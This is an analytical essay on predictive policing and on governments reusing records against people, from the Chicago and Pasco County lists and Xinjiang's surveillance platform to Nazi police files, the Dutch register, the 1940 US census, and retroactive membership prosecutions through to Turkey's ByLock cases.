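Officers often misread the scores. In one version of the model, 16.3% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but a district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for two years without their score falling.

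A score could have legal as well as social consequences. From 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", a visit in which police offered help and warned of consequences. People who received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Police also used scores to help choose people for targeted raids, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The inspector general concluded that the programme may have effectively punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

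The department responded that RAND had studied an early version. The police were using the fifth version by the time the evaluation appeared, but neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two to five, so there was no evidence that the later ones worked better. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, but the custom notifications continued, with commanders choosing people by other means.

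### Pasco County

From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it considered likely to commit crimes. It chose them using its analysts' judgement and a points system based largely on arrests, including arrests that led to no conviction. In a 2020 investigation, *Targeted*, the *Tampa Bay Times* found that deputies had repeatedly visited and questioned nearly 1,000 people over about five years, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. At least one in ten was under 18.

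When deputies found no crime, they sometimes enforced minor rules instead. They fined people for overgrown grass or missing mailbox numbers, and some of those fines went to parents who were not on the list. Many other households in the county presumably had long grass too, but deputies had no reason to measure it. The state can therefore use a minor rule that applies to everyone to punish a few people, without creating a new offence.

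The sheriff's office said that the programme reduced burglary and theft. The newspaper found that property crime had fallen by about as much in neighbouring areas, and that violent crime had risen in Pasco but fallen in those areas. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it gives no sign that the programme reduced crime.

Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights, including the rights to be free from unreasonable searches and to associate with family members, and agreed to pay $105,000. It had already ended the programme. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on how far police may go with such a list. The list was only part of the problem, since the sheriff's office could have kept one without sending deputies to people's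 doors. European Union law now bans some forecasts about individuals.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

American police usually started from an arrest, but in Xinjiang a phone app or an unexplained trip could be enough to raise suspicion. The government has held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the most detailed public account of how this policing worked, examines the mobile app that officials used to send information to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform and receive instructions from it.

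In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a version of the app dated 20 November 2017, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. They used the source code to recreate many of the app's screens and read its menus and instructions, and someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. But they had no login and never connected to the platform's servers, so some screens remained blank and they could not see most of how the central system worked. The app is therefore strong evidence of what the authorities told officials to look for, but weaker evidence of how the central system chose people or how often officials followed its instructions.

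The platform linked information about each resident to their identity number. Officials entered a person's height, blood type, religion, politics, car colour and bank account. Cameras and checkpoints recorded movements, and some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read the identifying codes of passing phones. Drivers had to swipe an identity card at petrol stations, so the platform could detect when someone other than the registered owner was filling up a car.

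A menu in the app listed 36 "person types" for special attention, the last of which was "other". A few had an obvious connection with security, such as people who had served a sentence for a security offence or who knew how to make explosives. Many concerned ordinary life, such as people who had returned from abroad, had too many children under family-planning rules, had stopped using a smartphone, or did not socialise with their neighbours and seldom used their front door. The list also included people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" and people who, for no apparent reason, did not take part in activities organised by the party or the local government. People who moved into an area were one type, and people who moved out were another.

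Officials also had to check phones for 51 network tools that the app treated as suspicious. Most were foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, or virtual private networks, which let users get around internet censorship. Using these tools was not a criminal offence in Chinese law. The app also had a category for people who stayed abroad longer than the authorities liked, which was not an offence either.

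Using an unusual amount of electricity could start an investigation. The platform sent an officer the meter reading and the dates on which a household had used the power. The officer had to find out why and choose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or owning tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer could also mark the person as suspicious because there was no explanation, and had to say whether the police should investigate further. The authorities called such irregularities "micro-clues". A phone that dropped off the network or a person using someone else's identity card set off the same procedure.

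Residents therefore had to account for lawful behaviour, and officials had to question them about it. The app sent officials "investigative missions", required a report on each one, scored their performance and let superiors check their progress. As part of the same campaign, the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal. This gave officials good reason to report doubtful cases instead of closing them, since they might be punished for wrongly clearing someone but probably not for wrongly referring someone.

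Suspicion also spread from one person to the next. The app directed officers to investigate relatives of people who had opened a new phone account, left the country or moved house, and to record the names and numbers of family members and contacts. Each investigation added people to the database, and the platform could then send further alerts about them. This resembles the feedback in the urn model, except that officers could add a record without finding a crime.

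The source code contained three responses to people the system picked out at checkpoints: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. The platform also generated lists of people for officials to consider for detention, and official documents urged them to take everyone who "ought to be taken". Detainees had no right to a lawyer. Human Rights Watch spoke to a woman whose husband travelled regularly to Xinjiang and had WhatsApp on his phone. He told the police that phones in the country where he lived came with it already installed, and his wife sent a receipt for the phone. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a political education camp.

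Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used statistical predictions alongside its simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Such rules are harder to check than forecasts. The Markup could compare forecasts with crimes in Plainfield because a forecast of burglary is wrong if no burglary happens. A rule that marks people as untrustworthy for switching off their phones makes no specific prediction, so no later event can show that it was wrong. Better statistics would not have helped the people it picked out, because the problem was what officials had decided to count as suspicious.

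The *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include a bulletin showing how often flags led to detention during one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention. About 22 people went to the camps for each one who entered the criminal process, where the authorities would at least have had to name an offence.

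A 2018 list from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, names more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged and gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch published an analysis of it in December 2020. The reasons include studying the Quran without state permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, having relatives abroad and being "generally untrustworthy". One woman was detained because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Only about one entry in ten mentioned terrorism or extremism. The list covers only detainees, so it cannot show how many people officials investigated and released, but it confirms that the app's categories led to detentions.

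The Chinese government says its measures in Xinjiang are lawful and prevent terrorism. There had been deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, and the government said in a March 2019 paper that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had completed their courses. The Chinese embassy in London called the *China Cables* a fabrication, and a foreign ministry spokesman said the Aksu analysis came from a biased organisation and was not worth refuting. Neither reply explained why a call from a sister abroad would be a sign of terrorism. The government's argument is strongest for the few person types with a direct link to violence, and a list of only those types would have been much shorter.

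Little is publicly known about how the platform has worked since 2025. Sania and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison of six systems, but the best evidence of its rules still comes from 2017 and 2018. Officials could add to or remove from the 36 types without passing a law or publishing anything, so the current list may be quite different.

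## What happened in the past when new laws were applied to existing records?

In 1885, Berlin's police set up a department to watch homosexual men. Its officers kept names and photographs, partly to deal with the blackmailers who preyed on these men. Sex between men was a crime throughout Germany but hard to prove, and the officers generally preferred watching the bars to closing them. The police could keep a man on file for decades. When Prince Max von Baden became chancellor in October 1918, insiders recalled that detectives had put him on their list when he was a young lieutenant in Berlin.

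Police in other German cities kept similar files, later called pink lists, and the Nazi government took them over in 1933. Officials in the Netherlands and the United States also compiled ordinary population records before the Second World War, and within a few years other officials used those records against some of the people listed in them.

### Section 175 and the police lists

Arolsen Archives' *The long road to legal reform* translates the 1872 wording of the offence, section 175 of the criminal code, as an "unnatural sex act committed between persons of male sex". Courts read this as covering only acts that resembled intercourse, so two men who had kissed or touched each other had not broken the law. Detectives usually needed a confession or a witness to get a conviction. Prosecutions were relatively rare, according to the Wiener Holocaust Library. Courts convicted 853 men in 1933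 and 948 in 1934. Parliament had begun moving towards full decriminalisation in 1929, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *Gay people*.

A new version of section 175 took effect on 1 September 1935. By then the government had banned every party but its own, so nobody in parliament could oppose it. The new text dropped the word "unnatural" and punished any man who committed "indecency" with another man. The supreme court later ruled that the men did not have to touch if one of them meant to arouse desire. A new section, 175a, allowed up to ten years' penal servitude for male prostitutes and for men over 21 who seduced younger ones.

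Convictions rose to 2,106 in 1935, 5,320 in 1936 and 8,562 in 1938, nine times the 1934 figure. The new wording cannot explain all of this rise, because convictions more than doubled in 1935, when it was in force for only the last four months. The police campaign had started earlier, after Hitler had Ernst Röhm, the homosexual leader of the Nazi stormtroopers, killed in the summer of 1934. That October the Gestapo, the secret police, told forces across the country to send in lists of men they knew to have been homosexually active. In October 1936 Heinrich Himmler, who ran the police, set up a central office to collect data on homosexual men and coordinate action against them.

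A file from the 1920s was poor evidence of what a man had done in 1936, but detectives could use it to decide whom to question. They read suspects' letters and address books and pressed the men for the names of partners, so one file could lead to several arrests. Other cases began with informers. The Magnus Hirschfeld Federal Foundation's *endangered living* (2025) lists denunciations by the public alongside state measures. There is no reliable count of convictions that began with a file from before 1933, so it is uncertain how much the old lists contributed to the increase. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the regime sent between 5,000 and 15,000 men to concentration camps as homosexual offenders.

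Police used the lists to search retrospectively. The 1935 act kept the rule that courts should judge conduct by the law in force when it took place, so its wider wording did not formally cover a man who had touched another man in 1932. But if police had put his name in a file that year, detectives could still visit him in 1936 and ask what he had done since. West Germany kept the 1935 wording until 1969.

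### Punishment by analogy

The statute that widened section 175 also rewrote section 2 of the code, which had allowed punishment only for acts already punishable by law. Judges could now punish an act that no law covered if it deserved punishment under the basic idea of some criminal law and according to "sound popular feeling". They were to apply the closest law.

The best-known legal criticism of this clause concerned Danzig's copy of it. Danzig (now Gdańsk, Poland) was a self-governing city whose constitution the League of Nations guaranteed. Its Nazi-led government, the Senate, adopted the analogy clause by decree in August 1935. Three opposition parties petitioned the League, which asked its court for an opinion. Danzig's representative argued that the old maxim "no crime without a law" should give way to a new one, "no crime without a punishment".

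The Permanent Court of International Justice (1935) found by nine votes to three that the decrees violated Danzig's constitution. Judges and prosecutors would have to decide for themselves what idea lay behind a law and what the public condemned, and their answers would differ. The criminal character of an act would therefore be "known to the judge alone". Danzig argued that its constitution allowed laws to restrict liberty and that the decrees had the force of law. The Court answered that such a law must itself define when people lose their liberty, since leaving this to the judge would make the constitutional guarantee worthless.

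The Court accepted that criminal laws often use general terms and that it can be hard to say how much discretion is too much, but it had no doubt that these decrees gave too much. Count Rostworowski dissented because he thought the Senate could not issue the decrees without the city's parliament, though he saw nothing unconstitutional in their content. Dionisio Anzilotti dissented because he thought the Court should not have answered the question at all. The Senate amended the decrees in 1936, according to correspondence in the League of Nations journal. Germany had left the League in 1933 and kept its own clause until the Allies abolished it after the war.

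The analogy clause let police start with a file on someone's conduct and look for an offence that came close, instead of starting with a written offence and looking for people whose conduct fit it. The clause formally applied only to the future, but its effect was retroactive because judges worked out the rule after the act and then punished people under it. German courts seem to have used it fairly rarely, perhaps because they could get similar results by interpreting existing offences broadly, as they did with section 175.

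In March 1933, the German government passed an openly retroactive law. Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, had set fire to the parliament building on 27 February, when arson did not carry the death penalty. The new law extended the death penalty to arson committed since 31 January, and the state executed van der Lubbe in January 1934.

### Custody without a crime

From November 1933, police in Prussia, the largest German state, could hold repeat offenders in "preventive custody" without trial, which in practice meant in a concentration camp. In March 1937 Himmler had about 2,000 people across Germany arrested in this way, using names that police forces had compiled from their records.

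An Interior Ministry decree of 14 December 1937 set national rules covering people with several past convictions and anyone who endangered the public through "asocial" behaviour, whether or not that person was a criminal. Guidelines of April 1938 defined asocial people as those who showed, even by conduct that broke no law, that they would not fit into the community. The examples included beggars, prostitutes, alcoholics, Roma and people who avoided work.

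Welfare offices and labour exchanges already had files on many of these people, because they had applied for help or refused a job. In June 1938 the head of the security police, Reinhard Heydrich, ordered each criminal police district to arrest at least 200 men who were fit for work but supposedly unwilling to work. Officers were also to arrest Jewish men who had ever served a prison sentence of more than a month. The police sent about 10,000 men to the camps. The quotas gave officers a reason to go through whatever files they could find, including those of men who had jobs.

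For people with past convictions, the decree was retroactive. A man who had served three sentences for theft by 1930 could now be detained indefinitely. The government called this prevention rather than punishment, so it could claim that the principle of legality did not apply. Among beggars and the unemployed, police mainly used the files to find people who had committed no offence.

In July 1940 Himmler also ordered police to take homosexual men who had "seduced" more than one partner into preventive custody when they left prison. Section 175 never covered women, but police sent some lesbians to the camps, often as "asocials". Historians still disagree about whether the state persecuted lesbians as a group or whether police noticed these women for other reasons.

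### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers in Europe, which it used for ordinary local administration. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant in charge, standardised it in the 1930s so that each resident had a card that recorded their address, family and religion and was forwarded when they moved. Early in 1940 the Dutch government rejected Lentz's plan for a compulsory identity card because it thought that requiring people to carry one would treat them like criminals. Germany invaded in May, and the occupation authorities adopted the identity card. It had a photograph and a fingerprint and was hard to forge, and Jewish people's cards later carried a large J.

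In January 1941 the German occupation authorities in the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reports that 160,820 people did so and that hardly anyone refused. One reason may be that the municipal cards already gave people's religion. Of those who registered, officials classed 140,001 as Jews. Clerks added the information to the population register and compiled a central card index, with a copy for the German agency that selected people for deportation. The first trains left for the death camps in July 1942.

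About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The historian Johan Blom attributed much of this difference to the efficiency of the Dutch administration, above all the nearly complete register and the identity card. Population records were less reliable in Belgium and France, where people were more used to evading the authorities. The occupiers made Jews register in all three countries, so the difference lay in the quality of the records and in how easily a person could live under a false name.

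Croes and Peter Tammes tested explanations for the low survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands by matching wartime lists of Jewish residents from 306 municipalities against a book of the dead. They found that 52% survived in Enschede and 46% in the city of Utrecht, but only 25% in Amsterdam and 12% in Winschoten. Croes concludes that registration made persecution easier but cannot explain the low national rate, because officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere.

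The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. Suppose the register had lowered survival by 20 percentage points in every town. Without it, 72% would have survived in Enschede and 32% in Winschoten, and the gap would still have been 40 points. A comparison of Dutch towns cannot detect something that affected all of them equally, even if it accounts for much of the difference between the Netherlands and Belgium.

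Croes's own explanation is the hunt for people in hiding. At least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, and the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them, or roughly 43%. In Belgium, at most 8,240 of about 30,000 were caught, or roughly 27%. A register could give the police the address someone had left but not where they had gone, so the police relied on informers, detectives and bounty hunters. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis was paid to catch Jews and caught about 8,370, some of them in hiding. In the province of Utrecht, loosely supervised detectives let many Jews go, sometimes for a bribe, and 51% of the province's Jews survived.

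These figures are rough, and the statistics on police effort are mixed. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, but the districts where the security police hunted hardest for hidden Jews did not have the lowest survival. The effect of the hunt is also hard to separate from the effect of the records, because people in hiding needed papers when they had to go out, and a card that was difficult to forge probably made them easier to catch. The register very likely increased the share of Jews who were killed, but nobody has shown by how much.

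The German occupiers of the Netherlands defined Jews by their ancestry and used the records to find out who people were and where they lived. This did not involve a retroactive criminal law. After the liberation, the Dutch government had the registration forms destroyed, and in April 1946 it told municipalities to send in the population cards marked with a J so that they could be destroyed too. Croes and Tammes were able to do their research because many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police.

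### The 1940 census in the United States

When Americans answered the census of April 1940, the law let officials use their answers only for statistics and never to harm the person concerned. The intelligence agencies had already tried to change this (Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, 2006). In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual census records to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Austin, opposed it, and the government dropped it, partly for fear that people would stop answering.

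Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, J. C. Capt began working to lift the confidentiality rules, and kept trying after one bill stalled and a proposed executive order failed. In February 1942 Capt had an amendment added to the Second War Powers Act, which became law on 27 March. The amendment let the Commerce Department give any census record to another government agency that asked for it in connection with the war.

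President Roosevelt's order of 19 February 1942 allowed the army to exclude people from military areas, and the army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The Census Bureau had already copied the punched cards for everyone it had counted as Japanese, and in late February it sent its chief statistician to the army's headquarters in San Francisco. The Bureau prepared tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each city block. In its report, the War Department called the census "the most important single source of information" before the removal.

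These tables contained no names. The army posted orders telling everyone of Japanese descent in an area to report, and needed to know how many people to expect so it could plan transport and camps. Seltzer and Anderson call such tables "meso data", meaning figures for areas small enough that officials can use them to target a group. Rules that protect only individual records do not cover these tables.

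Whether the tables were legal depends on how one reads the old law. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that investigated the removal, Okamura pointed out that the Bureau helped before the 1942 act took effect, and argued that imprisonment was plainly a detriment. Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980, replied that the rule applied only to information that identified individuals. The Bureau's lawyers never had to defend this view in court.

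For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had not released names. In 2007 Scientific American's *Confirmed* reported that Anderson and Seltzer had found memos showing that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and addresses of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area for the Secret Service, which was investigating an alleged threat to the president. The Bureau supplied them in seven days. The list covered 79 people, according to The Daily Herald. Seltzer took the speed as a sign that such requests were routine, but the two researchers found no similar list for the West Coast. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

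The army would probably have removed Japanese Americans even without the census, since it wanted them gone and could have counted them by other means, although more slowly. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, had wanted access to the census records but thought the case for mass removal had not been made.

In 1942 Congress retroactively changed the rules protecting the answers people had given in the 1940 census. The removal of Japanese Americans did not involve retroactive criminal law, because it punished nobody for a past act. The Census Bureau had set a precedent during the First World War, when it gave the authorities information on several hundred young men whom they wanted to prosecute for evading the draft.

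### How far the comparison with today holds

Except for the police files, officials had created these records for purposes that most people would have accepted, such as local administration, welfare and counting the population. Most of the harm came from custody, deportation and removal, which governments did not treat as punishment. A strict ban on retroactive punishment would have saved van der Lubbe's life but would not by itself have protected many of the other victims.

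These cases also ended badly, so they show what officials can do with a record but not how likely they are to do it. Many states have kept similar records without using them for persecution. Denmark had compulsory population registers from 1924, and more than nine in ten of its Jews survived, mostly because other Danes helped them escape to Sweden in 1943.

Using the records took far more work than it would now. Even with 25 extra typists from the Jewish Council, the Dutch inspectorate needed several months to make its card index, and the German police became so impatient that they asked municipalities for separate lists. A computer could produce the same index in seconds. The old records also held much less information. The Dutch cards and the census listed people's addresses and origins but almost nothing about what they did, and only the files on homosexual men resembled the location logs,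 messages and payment records that police can search today. A face register also makes it harder to live under a false name than the Dutch identity card did, because a forger can't replace a face.

People in many countries now have more legal protection, including data protection laws and courts that can strike down a statute. But a statute also protected the 1940 census, and the head of the agency responsible for the data led the effort to remove that protection. Austin could resist in 1940 partly because the Bureau needed people to answer its questions. Operators of number-plate cameras and phone networks don't depend on that kind of cooperation, so the people they record have less power to object by refusing to take part.

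## How has membership of a party or movement been made an offence after the fact?

A government that wants to act against people who belonged to a party while it was legal first has to find out who they were. Unlike a burglary, membership leaves no physical damage and no victim to report it. Members fill in a form, pay a subscription and go to meetings, often in private, and nobody has a reason to report them at the time. The evidence has to come from a membership list, an informer, the person's own admission or data that somebody kept for another reason.

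Britain's July 2025 ban on the protest group Palestine Action applied only to people who stayed in it. Some other governments have passed laws that also covered people who had already left. In other countries the offence stayed the same, but officials decided that an organisation that had operated openly for years was criminal, and judges treated old links with it as proof of guilt.

Germany's one-party law did not formally punish past membership, so having been a Social Democrat in 1932 was not an offence. The German government's *Law Against the Creation of New Parties* (1933) made the Nazi party the only party in the country and set a penalty of up to three years' imprisonment for trying to keep another party together or found a new one. Some parties went underground and others dissolved under pressure, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law against the Founding of New Parties*.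 The police did not need a retroactive law to find their members. After the parliament fire in February 1933, they had already arrested thousands of communists, partly from lists that the Prussian political police drew up before Hitler came to power.

### The Smith Act and the FBI's lists

In June 1940 the United States Congress passed the Alien Registration Act, usually called the Smith Act. The act made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, to organise a group that advocated this, or to belong to such a group knowing its purposes. It also required foreigners living in the country to register and give their fingerprints, and about five million did.

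Since 1939 the FBI had been compiling its own index of people to detain in an emergency, including suspected communists, on the orders of its director, J. Edgar Hoover. In 1943 the attorney general, Francis Biddle, ordered Hoover to stop, because no law authorised the index and Biddle thought it impossible to judge how dangerous someone was in the abstract. Hoover renamed it the Security Index and told agents not to mention it outside the FBI. It contained about 26,000 names by the end of 1954.

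Congress authorised emergency detention in 1950, but on narrower criteria than the FBI was already using for its index, and the Justice Department secretly allowed the FBI to keep its own criteria. When Congress repealed the detention law in 1971, the FBI renamed the index again and kept it. The government never used the index for mass detention.

In 1949 a New York jury convicted 11 leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to organise the party and to teach the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors relied on works by Marx, Lenin and Stalin that the party used in its classes, and on informers such as Herbert Philbrick, an advertising man who had spent nine years in the party for the FBI. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). The main opinion weighed the gravity of the threatened harm, discounted by its improbability,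 against the restriction on speech. Because overthrowing the government would be so grave a harm, even a small chance of it could justify a conviction. The government then prosecuted more than a hundred lower-ranking party officials.

The Court reversed course in *Yates v. United States* (1957), which concerned 14 party officials in California. It distinguished urging people to do something, now or later, from teaching them to believe something. A lecturer could argue that revolution was inevitable, but could not tell students to prepare to take part in it. The Court also held that to "organise" the party meant to found it, which its leaders had last done in 1945, so the time limit for prosecuting them on that charge had passed. It acquitted five defendants, and the government dropped its case against the other nine. In 1962 Congress redefined "organise" to include recruiting members and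 forming new branches.

The Court settled the meaning of the membership clause in two decisions on the same day in June 1961. Junius Scales, who had led the party in North and South Carolina, argued that the clause punished people for their associations. The Court upheld the clause and his conviction by five votes to four, but read the clause narrowly because "guilt is personal". Prosecutors had to show that the defendant was an active rather than nominal member, who knew that the party advocated violent overthrow and specifically intended to bring it about. In *Noto v. United States* the Court unanimously overturned the conviction of a party official from New York State because there was too little evidence that the party was calling for violence. It warned against punishing people who sympathised only with a group's lawful aims.

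Under this test a name on a membership list proves almost nothing, since it shows neither activity nor intent. The case against Scales depended on informers who had heard him speak, including a law student he had recruited and taught, and few members had an FBI informer so close to them. The FBI could still use a list to decide whom to follow, but convicting the people on it became very difficult. Scales left the party in 1957 and went to prison in 1961 for his membership in years when the clause was already in force. He served 15 months of a six-year sentence before President Kennedy released him, and he was the only person to go to prison under the clause.

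### Deported for having once belonged

The Smith Act was much harsher on foreigners. A law of 1918 had made membership of certain subversive organisations a ground for deportation. In 1939, in *Kessler v. Strecker*, the Supreme Court read it as covering only people who were still members when the government began proceedings. The Communist Party then dropped its foreign members. Congress responded in the Smith Act by making deportation mandatory for any foreigner who had belonged to such an organisation at any time after entering the country, and by removing the time limit for starting a case.

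The U.S. Supreme Court decided three such cases together in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952). Peter Harisiades came from Greece in 1916, aged 13. He joined the party in 1925, worked as an organiser and edited its Greek newspaper until the party dropped him in 1939, and he still believed in its principles. Luigi Mascitti, from Italy, was a member from 1923 until he resigned in 1929, apparently because he lost interest. Dora Coleman, born in Russia, joined three times for a year or two, each time over some injustice the party was fighting, and never held office. All three had lived in the country for more than 30 years and had children who were American citizens.

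Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the majority, gave two answers to the objection that the act was retroactive. First, Congress had warned foreigners since 1920 not to join organisations that advocated violent overthrow, so the three knew that joining was forbidden and what the consequences could be. Second, even if the act was retroactive, the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* (after-the-fact) laws covered only criminal punishment, and the Court had long treated deportation as a civil matter. Jackson conceded that both doctrines might be debatable if they were new, but thought it too late to reopen them.

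The first answer suits Harisiades better than Mascitti. In 1939 the Court read the old law as not allowing the deportation of a foreigner who had joined the party but since left it, and Mascitti had been out for a decade by then. The old law had warned foreigners against joining, but not that they could be deported even after leaving. Jackson replied that the party's mass expulsion had made resignations meaningless as a sign of a change of heart, and that Congress did not have to sort sincere leavers from tactical ones. That explains why Congress might distrust someone the party dropped in 1939, but hardly why it would distrust someone who resigned in 1929.

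The decision therefore rests mainly on the second answer, which depends on what counts as punishment. After the Civil War the Court had struck down rules that barred former Confederate sympathisers from professions such as the law and the priesthood, because it considered them criminal penalties in disguise. Jackson acknowledged those cases but said they had never governed deportation. The German police had used a similar distinction between prevention and punishment in 1937 to justify a far more brutal measure. The majority also thought that policy towards foreigners was largely for Congress to decide, whether or not the judges agreed with it.

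Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He saw only two possible grounds for the act: that a former communist remained dangerous for life, or that the state could banish people for opinions they used to hold. He thought both were contrary to the Bill of Rights. Banishment was punishment "in the practical sense", he wrote, and Congress was banishing people "not for what they are but for what they once were". Douglas would have allowed deportation if a hearing in each case showed that the person was dangerous now.

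The U.S. Supreme Court later moved some way towards the dissent. Charles Rowoldt, a foreigner who had lived in the United States since 1914, paid party dues and attended meetings for about a year from 1935, and worked briefly at an outlet for communist literature. According to a law review note, *Aliens*, Rowoldt told the immigration hearing that he had seen the party only as a way to get economic necessities. In *Rowoldt v. Perfetto* (1957), the Court held that the law required a "meaningful association" with the party, and that Rowoldt's testimony did not prove one. Congress could still make past membership grounds for deportation, but the government now had to show that the membership had some political content.

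### Labels for former communists in South Africa and Indonesia

South Africa's Suppression of Communism Act took effect in July 1950. Harmer, in *Chronology*, quotes a definition of communism that included any scheme for political, economic, social or industrial change through "disorder or disturbances", and any scheme that encouraged hostility between white and non-white people. Someone who organised an illegal strike against racial segregation could meet this definition even if they had never read Marx. A booklet published for the Indian government around 1951, reproduced in The National Archives' *Apartheid in South Africa*, correctly predicted that the government would pursue apartheid "in the guise of action against Communism". In 1952 a court convicted Nelson Mandela and 19 others of "statutory communism" for leading a campaign of peaceful disobedience, though the judge acknowledged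 that this had nothing to do with communism in the usual sense.

The Communist Party had dissolved itself a few weeks before the act took effect, so its members could say that they had never belonged to an unlawful organisation. An amendment of 1951 closed this gap by extending the term "communist" to anyone who had ever been a communist, including before the act. An official called the liquidator put their names on a list, and the minister of justice could then bar them from public office, organisations and meetings. The government did not prosecute them for their old membership, but they could be imprisoned if they disobeyed a ban.

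Sam Kahn, one of the few members of parliament whom black voters could elect, lost his seat in this way in 1952. The voters replaced him with Brian Bunting, another former communist, whom parliament expelled in 1953. They then elected Ray Alexander, but police stopped her from entering the parliament building.

In 1965 Indonesia's Communist Party was legal and close to the president, and had about three million members. The army blamed it for a failed coup that October. Soldiers and militias killed some 500,000 people or more over the following months, and the authorities detained perhaps a million. General Suharto banned the party in March 1966, after much of the killing had taken place. Members had joined openly, and newspapers had reported the posts that many of them held. An American embassy official, Robert Martens, later acknowledged giving the army the names of several thousand party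 members, mostly taken from the communist press.

Courts tried only about a thousand of the detainees. The rest were freed without a conviction by the end of the 1970s, but the government marked their identity cards "ET", for former political prisoner. They could not work as civil servants, teachers or soldiers, and from the early 1980s officials also screened their relatives. Like the J on Jewish people's cards in the occupied Netherlands, the mark let any clerk or employer who asked for the card learn the holder's status without looking anything up. The government dropped the ET mark in 1995. Former members could not stand for parliament until the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2004, almost 40 years after the party ban.

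### ByLock

In July 2016 a group within the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. They bombarded the parliament building, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in Pennsylvania whose movement ran schools, associations and businesses across Turkey. The movement denied involvement.

Membership of an armed terrorist organisation was already a crime in Turkey, but the official view of the Gülen movement changed. Gülen's acquittal on a charge of leading a terrorist organisation became final in 2008. The National Security Council, an advisory body, called the movement a threat to public peace in February 2014 and a terrorist organisation in May 2016. Millions of people had legally used its schools, banked with Bank Asya or joined unions close to it.

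The authorities used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, to identify members of the secret organisation they believed existed inside the movement. The European Court of Human Rights' *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes how Turkey's intelligence agency gained access to the app's main server in Lithuania early in 2016 and took its data, including the internet addresses of people who had connected to it. Mobile operators share one such address among many customers, so investigators compared the server's data with the operators' traffic records to work out which subscriber had connected. Police then received lists of names. All the data dated from before the council called the movement terrorist and before the coup attempt.

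Turkish courts reasoned that only members would have used ByLock, partly because users had to exchange codes before they could write to each other. On that reasoning, being on the list of users was close to an admission of membership. But in December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to the app, because other apps had connected the phones to its server without their owners' knowledge. Police had treated thousands of these owners as members of a terrorist organisation.

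Yüksel Yalçınkaya was a schoolteacher in Kayseri. In September 2016 local police reported on 147 dismissed teachers and described Yalçınkaya as a user of the ByLock app without saying how they knew. The other evidence was an anonymous call, a Bank Asya account, and membership of a teachers' union and an association thought to be close to the movement. Yalçınkaya denied using the app and said he had opened the account to receive payment for a project run with the education ministry. A court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

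The case went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which hears the most important cases, found three violations in September 2023:

- Article 7 contains the principle of legality. Turkish law required proof that a member knew the organisation's aims and intended to further them. The Turkish courts had inferred all of this almost automatically from use of the app, which nobody could have foreseen when using it. Eleven judges agreed and six dissented. The Convention does not allow states to suspend Article 7, even in an emergency.
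- Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The defence never saw the raw data from the server, and the courts neither explained why nor dealt with serious questions about the data's reliability.
- Article 11 protects freedom of association. The courts had used Yalçınkaya's membership of a legal union and a legal association to support the conviction.

The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that a covert movement posed unusual difficulties for prosecutors, and it did not say that police must ignore such data. It objected that the national courts had replaced the elements of the offence with a technical fact. The American test in Scales also required proof of what the individual member intended.

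The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights objected mainly that Turkish judges had never asked whether the evidence proved intent, and less that the evidence was weak. Turkey's justice minister thought the court had no business reassessing evidence that Turkish courts at every level had found sufficient, Euronews (2023) reported. This objection has some force, because an international court usually leaves the facts to national judges, but it does not answer the Grand Chamber's main criticism.

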